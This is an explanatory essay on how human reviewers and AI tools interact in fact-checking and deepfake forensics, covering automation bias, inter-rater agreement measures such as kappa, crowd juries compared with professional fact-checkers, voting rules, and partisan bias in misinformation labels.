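Some newer tools draft a verdict and invite the fact-checker to correct it, so a reviewer who notices an error has control only if the tool applies the correction. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, compared two ways of correcting a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its steps before answering. In an ordinary dialogue, the fact-checker replies to the model's answer and the model tries again. In Co-FactChecker, a second model turns the fact-checker's comments into edits to the written steps, deleting or correcting the faulty ones, and the first model continues from the edited version.

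The design is based on the idea that a dialogue can only add to a faulty argument. In the paper's proof, a faulty step that stays in view raises the lowest error the model can reach by β. Deleting the step removes β, which more feedback can't do. The proof assumes that the old step keeps influencing the answer, which is most of what it is meant to prove, so the case for the design depends on the tests.

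Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers in language technology tried both methods on 14 claims, with three rounds of feedback. Overall, they preferred Co-FactChecker and found it took less effort. They rated the practical usefulness of working with the AI at 3.3 out of 5. One participant saw the editing model misinterpret a comment, after which the reasoning went wrong and was hard to correct. With both methods, the model often treated the retrieved evidence as sufficient when it wasn't, and was then hard to correct.

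That small trial measured preferences, not how many errors people caught. The larger tests used a language model in place of the expert and let it consult the published fact-check, but agreement with the published labels remained low. On a set of 987 claims, the F1 score was 0.17 for the model alone, 0.24 with dialogue and 0.28 with Co-FactChecker. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrong labels. The gap between dialogue and Co-FactChecker was small enough to be chance, and it narrowed when the researchers used larger models. Many of the labels were similar, such as "mostly false" and "mixture", so some of the failures were near misses. Still, a newsroom that adopts such a tool should let fact-checkers set the label directly, because reviewers who can only try to persuade the model do not control the verdict.

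People can also lose competence if the software does most of the checking. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested what 961 American adults had learned from an AI fact-checking system. One group received a summary with a suggested verdict. Another explored the evidence step by step, with prompts to form a provisional view. A third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked claims using any websites or tools they would normally use. Ten days later, everyone who returned judged new claims without the system.

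| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Searching alone gave people an immediate advantage over those who read unrelated news, and the AI's help roughly doubled that advantage. Ten days later, people who had used the AI did no better on claims they hadn't seen than people who had read the news.

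The 77.1% for people who searched alone is less certain because the researchers recruited that group later instead of randomly assigning people to it alongside the others. Only 46% of its members came back, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been the most capable. Churina and colleagues estimate that the advantage would remain after a pessimistic correction for this. The group had also practised under the same conditions as the final test, unlike the AI users.

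The experiment suggests that an organisation can't expect new reviewers to become competent just by working through a tool's verdicts. A reviewer who has never checked claims unaided is poorly prepared to override the tool when it fails. The experiment doesn't show that AI erodes skills people already have, because the AI users ended up no worse than the people who read the news.

In the same study's comparison of Althea with four commercial tools, every tool rated the two claims of mixed truth as simply true or false. Meta's Partly False and Missing Context ratings exist for such claims. A reviewer who starts from a true-or-false verdict first has to realise that neither verdict is right.

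Only 29 participants across the four studies were journalists or fact-checkers, and none of the experiments tested a panel. The workers in the headline experiments saw other people's judgments, but each decided alone, without discussion or a vote. Discussion could help if one panel member spots an error and tells the others, but it could also make things worse if they all begin from the same score.

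### When forensic experts depend on tools

In 2025 cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, experts both corrected software and relied on it. Two WITNESS staff members described these cases in Tech Policy Press to illustrate lessons from the year, so the cases can't show how often experts do either.

The false alarm over editing overlays concerned a video from Georgia that someone had presented as evidence in legal proceedings against protesters. The overlays were blurred sections and a red circle marking a key area. An expert could recognise them as annotations by looking at the picture and considering the circle's purpose, but the detector's score didn't include this information.

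Similarly, a linguist who was a native Spanish speaker studied the rhythm and grammar of a recording of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, and helped confirm that it was authentic. To check another recording, supposedly of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team made its own AI clone of his voice and compared the two. Methods like this require genuine samples of the speaker's voice, which may not exist for a local official.

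Human reviewers also consider questions that a detector doesn't address. Fact-checkers asked the force about a leaked call in which a Georgian clergyman, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, seemed to withdraw his support for protests. They wanted to know whether AI had made the audio and whether he was the speaker. A detector could correctly find no AI in a recording of a human impersonator, so that result wouldn't have shown that Yurashvili was speaking.

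But the force's experts reported several times that they didn't know the local language or context. In those cases they had to rely on the tools alone and couldn't spot false positives or false negatives. Gaps in training data also limited the tools' accuracy in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Human review can therefore be missing in the languages where it is most needed.

In another case, a human rights group submitted extremely graphic footage. Some experts chose not to watch it and relied on the tools' outputs. Several tools gave consistent results, but they could all have made the same mistake. Many detectors analyse faces and do poorly on explosions, fires and night-time scenes.

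People can reasonably decline to watch such footage, and no review system should force them to. But a journalist may then mistake a set of software scores for an expert's opinion. An expert's report should therefore state whether a person examined the recording, whether that person understood the language, and which findings come only from tools. The journalist can then look for a speaker of the language or publish a more cautious conclusion.

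### Designs that protect independent judgment

A common proposal is to have reviewers judge an item before they see the classifier's score. Participants in the 2024 study did this and still moved towards wrong ratings after seeing the score, so writing down a first opinion doesn't prevent automation bias. Because nobody saw the score first, the study can't show whether this order reduced the bias. Recording the first judgment does let an organisation count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgment after seeing the score, and ask them to name the evidence that changed their minds.

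Hiding the score altogether would protect reviewers from bad advice, but they would also lose its help when it is right. Without the score, the crowdworkers would not have improved from 73% to 82%. A sensible compromise is to reveal the score after the first judgment and send disagreements to another person. If the queue contains only flagged posts, the first judgment still isn't fully blind, because the reviewer knows that each post has already raised suspicion.

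Independent double review asks two people to judge the same item without seeing each other's answers. Each reviewer in the override example catches 20% of the tool's 150 errors and wrongly objects to 2% of its correct outputs. If two such reviewers work independently, at least one will object to 54 of the errors (36%) and to about 34 correct outputs. If a third reviewer then judges those 88 items perfectly, 96 errors remain, compared with 120 if the third reviewer had seen only one person's objections.

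That gain disappears if both reviewers make the same mistakes for the same reason, which is more likely when they see the same score. Lu and colleagues found that the AI influenced people partly through their peers. It changed the judgments of earlier participants, and those judgments then swayed later ones. Participants gave slightly less weight to peers who agreed with the AI, but this didn't cancel the effect. When everyone on a panel has seen the score, they can all agree simply because the AI influenced them all.

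Double review also halves the number of items a fixed staff can cover. It makes most sense for labels with serious consequences, such as a False rating on a claim that software will match to thousands of copies.

An organisation can use seeded test items to measure how many machine errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reverse, which an override rate doesn't show. It slips in items whose correct label it already knows, some of them with a wrong machine score attached. It needs a fair number of seeded errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 10 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 33%.

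The test items also have to resemble ordinary work. Obvious mistakes will make reviewers look better than they are, and old hoaxes may test memory more than judgment. Lu and colleagues mixed eight dummy tasks with 16 real ones so that participants wouldn't notice the pattern, and a review team could disguise its tests the same way. Seeding works poorly for disputed claims because somebody has to decide the "correct" label in advance. It works better for altered media because the organisation can make the alteration itself and so knows the right label. Including a few items without a machine score would also show whether reviewers can still do the job alone.

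None of these designs covers posts that triage keeps out of the queue, so reviewers have to sample unflagged content to find errors there. In the earlier triage example, the classifier missed 1,000 false posts among the 976,100 it didn't flag. A random sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 false posts on average. To find ten on average, reviewers would have to check nearly 9,800 posts.

Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely or harmful makes the task manageable. Reviewers could draw extra posts from those that scored just below the threshold, those with large audiences and those in languages the classifier handles badly. If the organisation records each post's chance of selection, it can still estimate the total number of misses by giving more weight to posts that were less likely to be selected. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit could do the same on a small scale by occasionally sending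 its specialists a clip that fewer than three tools had flagged. Putting such items in the ordinary queue, unmarked, would also stop reviewers from assuming that everything they see is suspect.

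## How reliable are expert panels, and can lay juries match them?

Unlike test items planted in a review queue, most claims have no known correct label, so the usual way to check one expert's verdict is to ask another expert. In the best-known study of this, professional fact-checkers agreed much more often than expected by chance but still disagreed on about half of the articles. These disagreements also complicate the case for lay juries, because researchers usually score laypeople by how closely they match the professionals.

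### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater agreement* is how far reviewers give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but this can look impressive when nearly everything gets the same label. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that two reviewers judge 100 posts and each calls 10 of them false. They both call the same 4 posts false and both clear 84, so they agree on 88%. If each had picked 10 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, because 10% × 10% + 90% × 90% = 82%. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

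kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. If each reviewer had called 50 posts false and they had still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76.

This version, for two people, is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss's kappa handles larger panels by counting the pairs of reviewers who agree on each item. When three reviewers split two to one, for instance, one pair out of three agrees. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

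alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

Alpha works even when some judgments are missing, and it can count a disagreement between True and False as worse than one between False and Partly False. In the first example, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

Real studies show the same drop from raw to corrected agreement. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two people judged whether evidence settled 250 scientific claims. They agreed on 94.4% of them, for a kappa of 0.73. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a project on climate disinformation, also reports positive agreement because kappa and alpha can be misleadingly low when a label is rare. Positive agreement is the share of two annotators' uses of a label that the other one matched. The two reviewers above used the label "false" 20 times between them, and 8 of those uses matched, so their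 positive agreement is 2 × 4 ÷ (10 + 10) = 40%. Their low kappa was therefore not misleading, since they disagreed about most of the posts that either of them called false.

A very small sample can make kappa hard to interpret. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts judged health claims from Reddit against the same summaries of medical trials. In the final round of five claims, the experts were unanimous on three, and 20 of the 25 verdicts were that no relevant trial existed, yet kappa was only 0.12. That figure would mean little alone, but the experts also disagreed about which trials were relevant, with a kappa of 0.16 across 250 judgments.

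Kappa also depends on the formula used to estimate chance agreement. In *TSVer* (2025), annotators checked 304 claims from fact-checking sites and reached a kappa of 0.77, using a formula that assumes chance agreement depends only on the number of labels. Four labels give 25% chance agreement. Two labels give 50%, so the reviewers in the first example would score 0.76 under this formula instead of 0.33. Ranking two panels by kappas from different studies therefore requires care.

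### Three fact-checkers and 207 articles

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared three professional fact-checkers with 1,128 American laypeople. Facebook supplied 796 articles that its systems had selected for concerning civic or health topics, looking likely to be false or having spread widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then picked 207 of the rest at random.

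The fact-checkers were experienced freelancers who practised on 20 articles, with feedback and discussion, before working alone. They read each article in full, researched its central claim, and called it true, misleading or false, or said they were not sure. All three gave the same answer on 49.3% of articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. An average pair therefore agreed on 63.3% of articles (49.3% + 42.0% ÷ 3). Fleiss's kappa was 0.38, which implies that chance would produce about 41% agreement. *TSVer*'s formula would have given 0.51, so the choice of formula explains part of the gap between the two studies.

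The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven scales, such as how accurate and how unbiased it was, and the researchers averaged these scores. The average correlation between fact-checkers was 0.62, where 1 would mean that two people's scores rose and fell exactly together. It was 0.56 on the 109 political articles and 0.69 on the other 98. Four journalists who later rated the same articles correlated at 0.67, so the disagreement wasn't limited to the three freelance fact-checkers. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because the fact-checkers gave reasons for their differences in the practice discussions. Under Meta's present rules, a single fact-checker's rating can reduce a post's reach, so the label may depend on which fact-checker reviews the post.

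The laypeople, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, did no research. Each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence, and half also saw the publisher's name. They spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Allen and colleagues then simulated groups with equal numbers preferring Democrats and Republicans, and averaged each group's scores. When the publisher was shown, the average score of eight people correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58. Without it, the average of twelve people correlated at 0.57. Neither result was significantly below the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers, and for groups of 22 or more who saw the publisher, the correlation was significantly above 0.62.

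This comparison favours the laypeople because Allen and colleagues scored them against the average of three fact-checkers but scored each fact-checker against one colleague. An average is easier to predict because individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) looked at the supplementary results, which score both groups against a single fact-checker. On that basis, about fifty laypeople did slightly worse than one fact-checker, which is still a good result for people who read only two sentences. Ten such ratings cost about 90 cents.

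The laypeople were also less accurate on articles that the professional fact-checkers disagreed about. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a group of 26 laypeople who saw the publisher scored the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for those on which they were split. A lay jury could therefore clear easy cases from a queue, but it would be a poor way to settle cases that divide experts.

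Groups of people with above-average political knowledge needed roughly half as many members to match the correlation between fact-checkers. In groups of 26, though, selecting for knowledge brought no significant improvement. Large groups can tolerate some weak judges because individual mistakes partly cancel out.

### Why another study found the opposite

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues concluded in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021) that crowds could not perform as well as professionals. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular articles, all within 72 hours of publication. The researchers wrote in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) that the articles came from low-quality sites known for publishing false stories, and that about 90 American adults and several professional fact-checkers judged each one.

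The study treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as the truth. An individual fact-checker matched the others' most common answer 72.8% of the time. Ordinary and politically balanced crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for an individual fact-checker on the same articles. The fact-checkers only did internet research, so a newsroom that also telephoned sources might have set a higher standard.

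The researchers pointed to three differences from Allen and colleagues' design. Their own articles all came from dubious sites, whereas Facebook's selection included mainstream ones. Their participants read whole articles. The participants also judged stories while the news was fresh, often before anyone had published a fact-check, whereas many of Facebook's articles were months or years old.

Resnick and colleagues tested some of these explanations on 368 articles from both studies. One group of lay workers just read each article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit a link, and a third reviewed links that the second group had found. Each article received 54 ratings per group, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists also rated the articles. The researchers scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well its average rating predicted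 the rating of one journalist outside the panel, which removed the unfairness in the earlier comparison.

| What the laypeople did | People needed to match one journalist | To match two journalists | To match three journalists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Read it and searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read it and reviewed others' links | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

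The searchers' estimated performance overtakes that of three journalists when the group reaches 16, but the lead at that size is uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the articles, 18 searchers beat three journalists in only 66% of the samples, while all 54 did so in 97%. On the political articles from Facebook's set, even 54 laypeople failed to match three journalists.

On 98 articles from dubious sites in Godel and colleagues' collection, 19 or more laypeople outperformed three journalists, which weakens the idea that lay crowds can't handle such articles. Chance may also explain some of the original gap between the crowd and the professional. Resnick and colleagues noted that with 135 articles, a difference between 62% and 69% could easily arise even if the two were equally good.

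Resnick's participants judged the articles weeks or months after publication, when searches could turn up corrections, and nobody repeated the comparison at a different time. In *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) had ten crowdworkers judge each of 60 COVID-19 statements and repeated the task over four months. Averaged judgments agreed well with PolitiFact's ratings, but their quality depended heavily on when people made them. The case for lay juries is therefore weakest in the first hours of a hoax, when a label would be most useful.

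Searching also costs more. At the study's rate of one dollar per rating, a panel of 16 costs $16 an article, and collecting all 54 searchers' ratings typically took over 18 hours. The searchers may also have been unusually diligent, since only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read. Facebook, which had an interest in cheaper fact-checking, funded the study. Panels that search may be most useful for reviewing appeals or auditing a sample of past labels, where a day's delay does little harm.

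### Volunteers in a live election

A study of Australia's 2025 federal election did test people on fresh material. In *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026) trained volunteers to submit suspicious posts from their own feeds and sort them into 17 categories. Of the 419 who joined, 90 took part, including 13 with professional or research experience of misinformation. Over six weeks, the participants submitted 592 posts and made more than 3,000 assessments.

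The volunteers were good at finding claims. Their submissions included every election narrative in 34 fact-checks by the news agency Australian Associated Press. The accuracy of their verdicts is less certain. An independent assessor agreed with the crowd's verdict on 81% of a sample of posts, with a kappa of 0.42, but the sample held only 30 posts that the crowd had called simply false or true. With so few, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 91%. The assessor was also a single postgraduate researcher, and the fact-checker studies give little reason to treat any one person's verdict as final.

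When several volunteers rated the same post, an average of 64.7% chose the most popular category. They would probably have agreed less if they had not been able to see each other's answers before giving their own. They agreed most on political scams, conspiratorial claims and plainly false content, and less on "cherry-picking", which resembles Meta's Missing Context rating. Asking a jury whether a claim is false should therefore produce more consistent answers than asking it to choose among many kinds of misleading content.

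The volunteers chose what to submit and assess, so they weren't strictly a jury. About 10% of them made 70% of the assessments. Random assignment would have prevented a few enthusiasts from dominating the results.

### What counts as the truth when experts disagree?

All the comparisons score laypeople against professional opinion, so a layperson who judges a claim correctly is marked wrong if the professionals share a mistake about it. A 2026 benchmark shows how much the choice of reference answers can matter.

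Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, asked domain specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims taken from AI-written answers about political news. The specialists had a seemingly simple instruction to call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.47 on the claims used to develop the method and 0.39 on a new set of about 300. Experts agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.72, on whether whole answers were politically neutral, a task for which they had a detailed flowchart. A question that sounds subjective can therefore produce more consistent answers than a factual one if the rules are precise enough.

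Most disagreement about factual claims came from differences in how strictly people applied the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the United Nations Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists could find the same statements by the same governments and still disagree on whether they amounted to "most".

When the specialists disagreed, a more senior expert decided. Wilde and colleagues then had senior fact-checkers recheck over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim had an identifiable problem that made its truth debatable. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

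The 60% combines expert mistakes with ambiguous claims, so it doesn't mean that the AI was right 60% of the time. The review also left out claims that the AI labeled true and the experts labeled false, which might have exposed mistakes by the AI. Even so, it shows that expert labels can contain many errors that agreement among the experts won't reveal.

In other cases, experts disagree about what the claim means. Clinicians in Joseph and colleagues' study judged a Reddit user's statement that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took it to mean skipping periods, so they were judging different claims. A panel can reduce this problem by writing out the precise claim before anyone judges it, though the poster may have meant something else.

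Planted errors are the closest thing to an independent answer key. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave doctoral-level specialists claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers mixed in hidden test claims, four-fifths of which contained an error they had inserted. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They knew about the hidden tests and knew that their pay depended on passing them, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

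Huang and colleagues then treated each label as provisional. Whenever an AI system disagreed with the current label, it had to submit evidence, and an expert decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, the experts' accuracy on the test claims was 90.9%. Some of the improvement must come from the better AI, and planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. But the method is a useful model for a disinformation panel, which can publish its evidence with the label and reopen the case when someone produces better evidence.

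### What voting adds

Adding reviewers helps even when each one is fallible. Suppose three reviewers each get 80% of claims right and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of claims, and exactly two will be right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority will be right on 89.6%. With five reviewers, the majority will be right on 94.2%.

This is an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies only if each reviewer is right more than half the time. If each were right on only 40% of claims, a majority of three would be right on just 35.2%, and a larger panel would be right even less often.

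The reviewers' errors must also be independent. Suppose that half the time all three follow one shared judgment, perhaps because they have seen the same classifier score, and that this judgment is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then right on

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8%

of claims, so half of the gain from voting has gone. Even an enormous panel could not get past 90%, because half the time it would really have only one opinion.

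Reviewers can make the same mistakes without copying anyone. In a hypothetical set of claims, 75% are easy, and each reviewer is right about them 95% of the time. The rest are so deceptive that each reviewer is right only 35% of the time. Each reviewer is then right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right just 81.5% of the time and a majority of five 80.8%, because extra reviewers make the wrong answer more likely to win on the deceptive claims.

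Disinformation is especially likely to produce this pattern. In the classic example of a wise crowd, which the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox averaged within a pound of the truth. The 135-article study notes that an ox doesn't benefit from hiding its weight, whereas people design false stories to seem credible.

Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as the sum of the truth, an error shared by the rater's group and an error peculiar to the rater. Averaging a group's ratings reduces only the individual error. In their data, two random sets of 18 searchers correlated with each other at 0.94, but with a journalist at only 0.74. Part of the gap comes from the journalist's individual error, and the rest presumably comes from errors that one group shares and the other doesn't. Political leanings are one possible source of these shared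 errors.

Laypeople who reviewed others' links agreed with each other more than the independent searchers did, but larger groups of them were worse at predicting the journalists' judgments. Resnick and colleagues suspected that the shared links had led people to make the same mistakes. An organisation that judged its panels only by inter-rater agreement would therefore have chosen the worse method.

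### Majority or unanimity?

A majority rule treats labelling an accurate claim False and missing a false one as equally bad. A panel can trade one error for the other by changing how many votes a False label needs. The table uses illustrative numbers for 600 flagged claims, of which 100 are false, about the same share as in the earlier triage example. In it, each reviewer judges independently and is right 80% of the time on both false and accurate claims.

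| Rule for a False label | False claims labelled | Accurate claims labelled by mistake | Share of labels that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Two reviewers must both say false | 64 | 20 | 76% |
| At least two of three | 90 | 52 | 63% |
| All three | 51 | 4 | 93% |
| Any one of three | 99 | 244 | 29% |

A majority vote of three reviewers is right on nearly 90% of claims, but more than a third of its False labels are wrong because the queue holds five accurate claims for every false one. A unanimity rule almost eliminates these wrongful labels but misses about half of the false claims. Facebook's original rule, which required at least two organisations to dispute a story, falls between these two rules.

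Unanimity, like double review, is best kept for labels with serious consequences. A majority is enough for a mild notice. Requiring only one vote is useful for choosing which items to examine more closely, but it is far too loose for a public label.

The reliability of a unanimous verdict depends heavily on whether the reviewers judge independently. If the three reviewers follow one shared judgment half the time, they will unanimously mislabel 10.4% of accurate claims instead of 0.8%, which would mean 52 wrongful labels in the table instead of 4.

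Real panels also have more than two labels to choose from. In Allen and colleagues' study, a unanimity rule would have left just over half of the articles without a verdict, and a majority rule would have left out the 8.7% on which all three fact-checkers differed. When ratings form a scale, a panel can use the middle rating. Allen and colleagues recommend using average scores to lower posts gradually in the feed, which avoids drawing a sharp line between true and false. But a poster can't easily contest a gradual reduction that carries no label.

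Panels can save work by calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If each reviewer is 80% accurate, the first two disagree on 32% of claims, so the average claim takes 2.32 judgments instead of three. The verdicts are the same as if all three had voted, since a third vote can't overturn two that match.

### Does discussion help?

Two reviewers who haven't found the original footage can outvote one who has. Discussion lets the one who found it show the others the evidence. But it can also give a confident or senior member too much influence, and it ends the independence between reviewers' judgments that voting relies on.

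Evidence on whether discussion helps is mixed, and it is mostly indirect because none of these studies compared panels that deliberated with panels that only voted. Joseph and colleagues spent four hours in meetings with their clinicians to go over disagreements and improve the instructions, but the claims remained vague and agreement stayed low. In NewsBench, by contrast, the experts' alpha for classifying types of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined the written guidelines. Discussion probably helps most when it produces a clearer rule or when one member has evidence that the others lack.

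A panel can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by voting before it talks. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, each person who settled disputed labels first reviewed the claim alone, then joined a discussion, and the team recorded its reasons. Keeping the first votes as well would let a panel measure how often its members agreed independently. If it did this on some claims with known answers, it could also count how often discussion corrected a wrong majority and how often it overturned a right one.

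## How does a panel's membership bias its verdicts?

Voting and discussion can correct one reviewer's mistake, but not a leaning that most of the panel shares. Such a leaning can affect which claims the panel checks (*selection*), whether it judges a claim to be true (*judgment*), and which label it gives an ambiguous claim (*categorisation*).

Suppose two rival parties each publish a misleading chart about unemployment. Reviewers who favour one party might check only the other party's chart, which is a bias in selection. They might check both but accept a weaker source in defence of the chart they like, which is a bias in judgment. Or they might find the same flaw in both charts but rate one False and the other Missing Context. This is a bias in categorisation, and it matters under Meta's rules because the two ratings carry different penalties.

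A reviewer could judge every claim fairly and still check only one party's claims. Fact-checkers who defend the accuracy of their verdicts therefore haven't answered a complaint about which claims they choose to check.

### Unequal labels and unequal treatment

An even-handed panel can still give one political group more labels than another, a gap critics often point out, if that group posts more false items. In an illustrative example, two groups post 1,000 items each, and 10% of group A's items and 4% of group B's are false. If the panel catches 90% of the false items and mislabels 2% of the accurate ones, whichever group posted them, group A gets about twice as many labels.

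A biased panel could produce the same totals. In the lower half of the table, 7% of each group's items are false, but the panel is stricter with group A on both false and accurate items.

| | False items labelled | Accurate items labelled | Total labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handed panel, group A | 90 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 108 |
| Even-handed panel, group B | 36 of 40 | 19 of 960 | 55 |
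| Biased panel, group A | 63 of 70 | 45 of 930 | 108 |
| Biased panel, group B | 42 of 70 | 13 of 930 | 55 |

Equal label totals wouldn't prove fairness either. If the first panel had caught only 37 of group A's 100 false items, both groups would have received 55 labels, but the panel would have been too lenient on group A, missing 63 of its false items.

Rechecking only the labelled items can also mislead. About 17% of the even-handed panel's labels on group A are wrong, and 35% of its labels on group B, because group B posts fewer false items. Group B could sincerely complain that the panel wrongs it more often, even though the panel applies the same standard to everyone.

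A proper test of bias has to compare the panel's error rates on each group's false and accurate items, including items that the panel didn't label. Someone must first decide which items are false. If the same fact-checkers do this, the reference answers will contain any bias in their verdicts, so the test needs a reference judgment that critics accept.

### Ratings from a politically balanced public

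Mosleh, Yang and colleagues looked for such a reference in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They studied Twitter's account suspensions, not a panel's labels, but the problem is the same. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes how the researchers sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them supporting Joe Biden and half Donald Trump. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 4.5% of the Biden group and 19.6% of the Trump group.

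The researchers then measured the quality of the news that each group had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, divided equally among mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Because critics might reject these ratings as biased, the researchers also collected ratings from 970 laypeople from both parties. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, an earlier paper by Mosleh and Rand that also used 970 Americans, averaged the Democrats' and Republicans' ratings separately and then averaged the two results, so neither party gained influence by having more people in the sample.

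The Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, whether the fact-checkers or the laypeople rated the sites. Conservatives also shared more low-quality news when only Republicans rated the sites, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people in 16 countries.

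A rule against sharing low-quality news would therefore have affected Trump supporters more, even if nobody enforcing it had considered their politics. The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account, so the results don't establish that it followed such a rule, and MIT Sloan acknowledges that they don't rule out some bias by platforms.

The Republican-only ratings are a good answer to the common objection that "misinformation" is vague enough to cover any opinion the researchers dislike, at least when the alleged bias is partisan. However, the laypeople rated whole sites, and a distrusted site can publish an accurate story. They may also have marked down sites they didn't recognize, since the lowest-rated sites included obscure ones such as Real News Right Now and Not Allowed To.

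Reason also argues that timing matters, since Trump supporters were naturally more likely to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, whereas Democrats had more reason to share dubious excuses after losing in 2016. One of the additional datasets covered Facebook sharing in 2016 and showed the same association with conservatism, which weakens the objection but does not refute it.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied notes on individual posts instead of using site ratings. X, formerly Twitter, shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of 19,569 English-language notes that passed this test between January 2023 and June 2024, 69.8% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts. In a random sample of posts, Democrats had posted more than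 Republicans, so a surplus of Republican posts doesn't explain the gap.

Of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts, 10.4% passed, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. If biased note-writers had been targeting Republicans, users with opposing views should have rejected a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts. But the note-writers chose which posts to examine, so these data can't show how many misleading posts from either party they overlooked.

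### The charge of liberal bias

The case against American fact-checkers begins with their political leanings. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Nearly 100 Percent of Political Contributions From Fact Checkers Go to Democrats* reports that self-described fact checkers gave $22,683 in political donations over four election cycles, all but $103 of it to Democrats and liberal groups. The sum is small, donors may be more partisan than their colleagues, and "fact checker" is also the job title of magazine staff who check articles before publication. *6 Ways Fact Checkers are Biased*, by AllSides, an American company that rates media bias, also places most fact-checkers on the left or in the centre. Both findings concern people's leanings and outlets' reputations, and critics still have to show that these affect the fact-checkers' work.

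Some critics try to show this bias by counting fact-checks. Graham (2023), in *Unlike Politicians, Numbers Don’t Lie*, cited a Fox News report that CNN's Daniel Dale had not published a fact-check of President Biden for eleven weeks. In the same period, Dale produced 21 articles or broadcasts that checked Republicans, mostly Trump. It is reasonable to question an eleven-week gap for a sitting president, but the count compares one man with a whole party and leaves out how many false claims each side made.

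Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the majority whom it never checked. Twenty per cent of members received 90% of the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders received more checks than all the members from 22 states combined.

After adjusting for differences such as news coverage, leadership positions and the quality of the links that members shared, the researchers found that a Republican received 0.03 more checks a year than a Democrat, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. Party leaders received about two more checks a year than other members, so prominence mattered much more than party. But the average member received only 0.38 checks a year, so the interval includes a modest partisan difference. The study also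 left out presidents, who attract many of the complaints.

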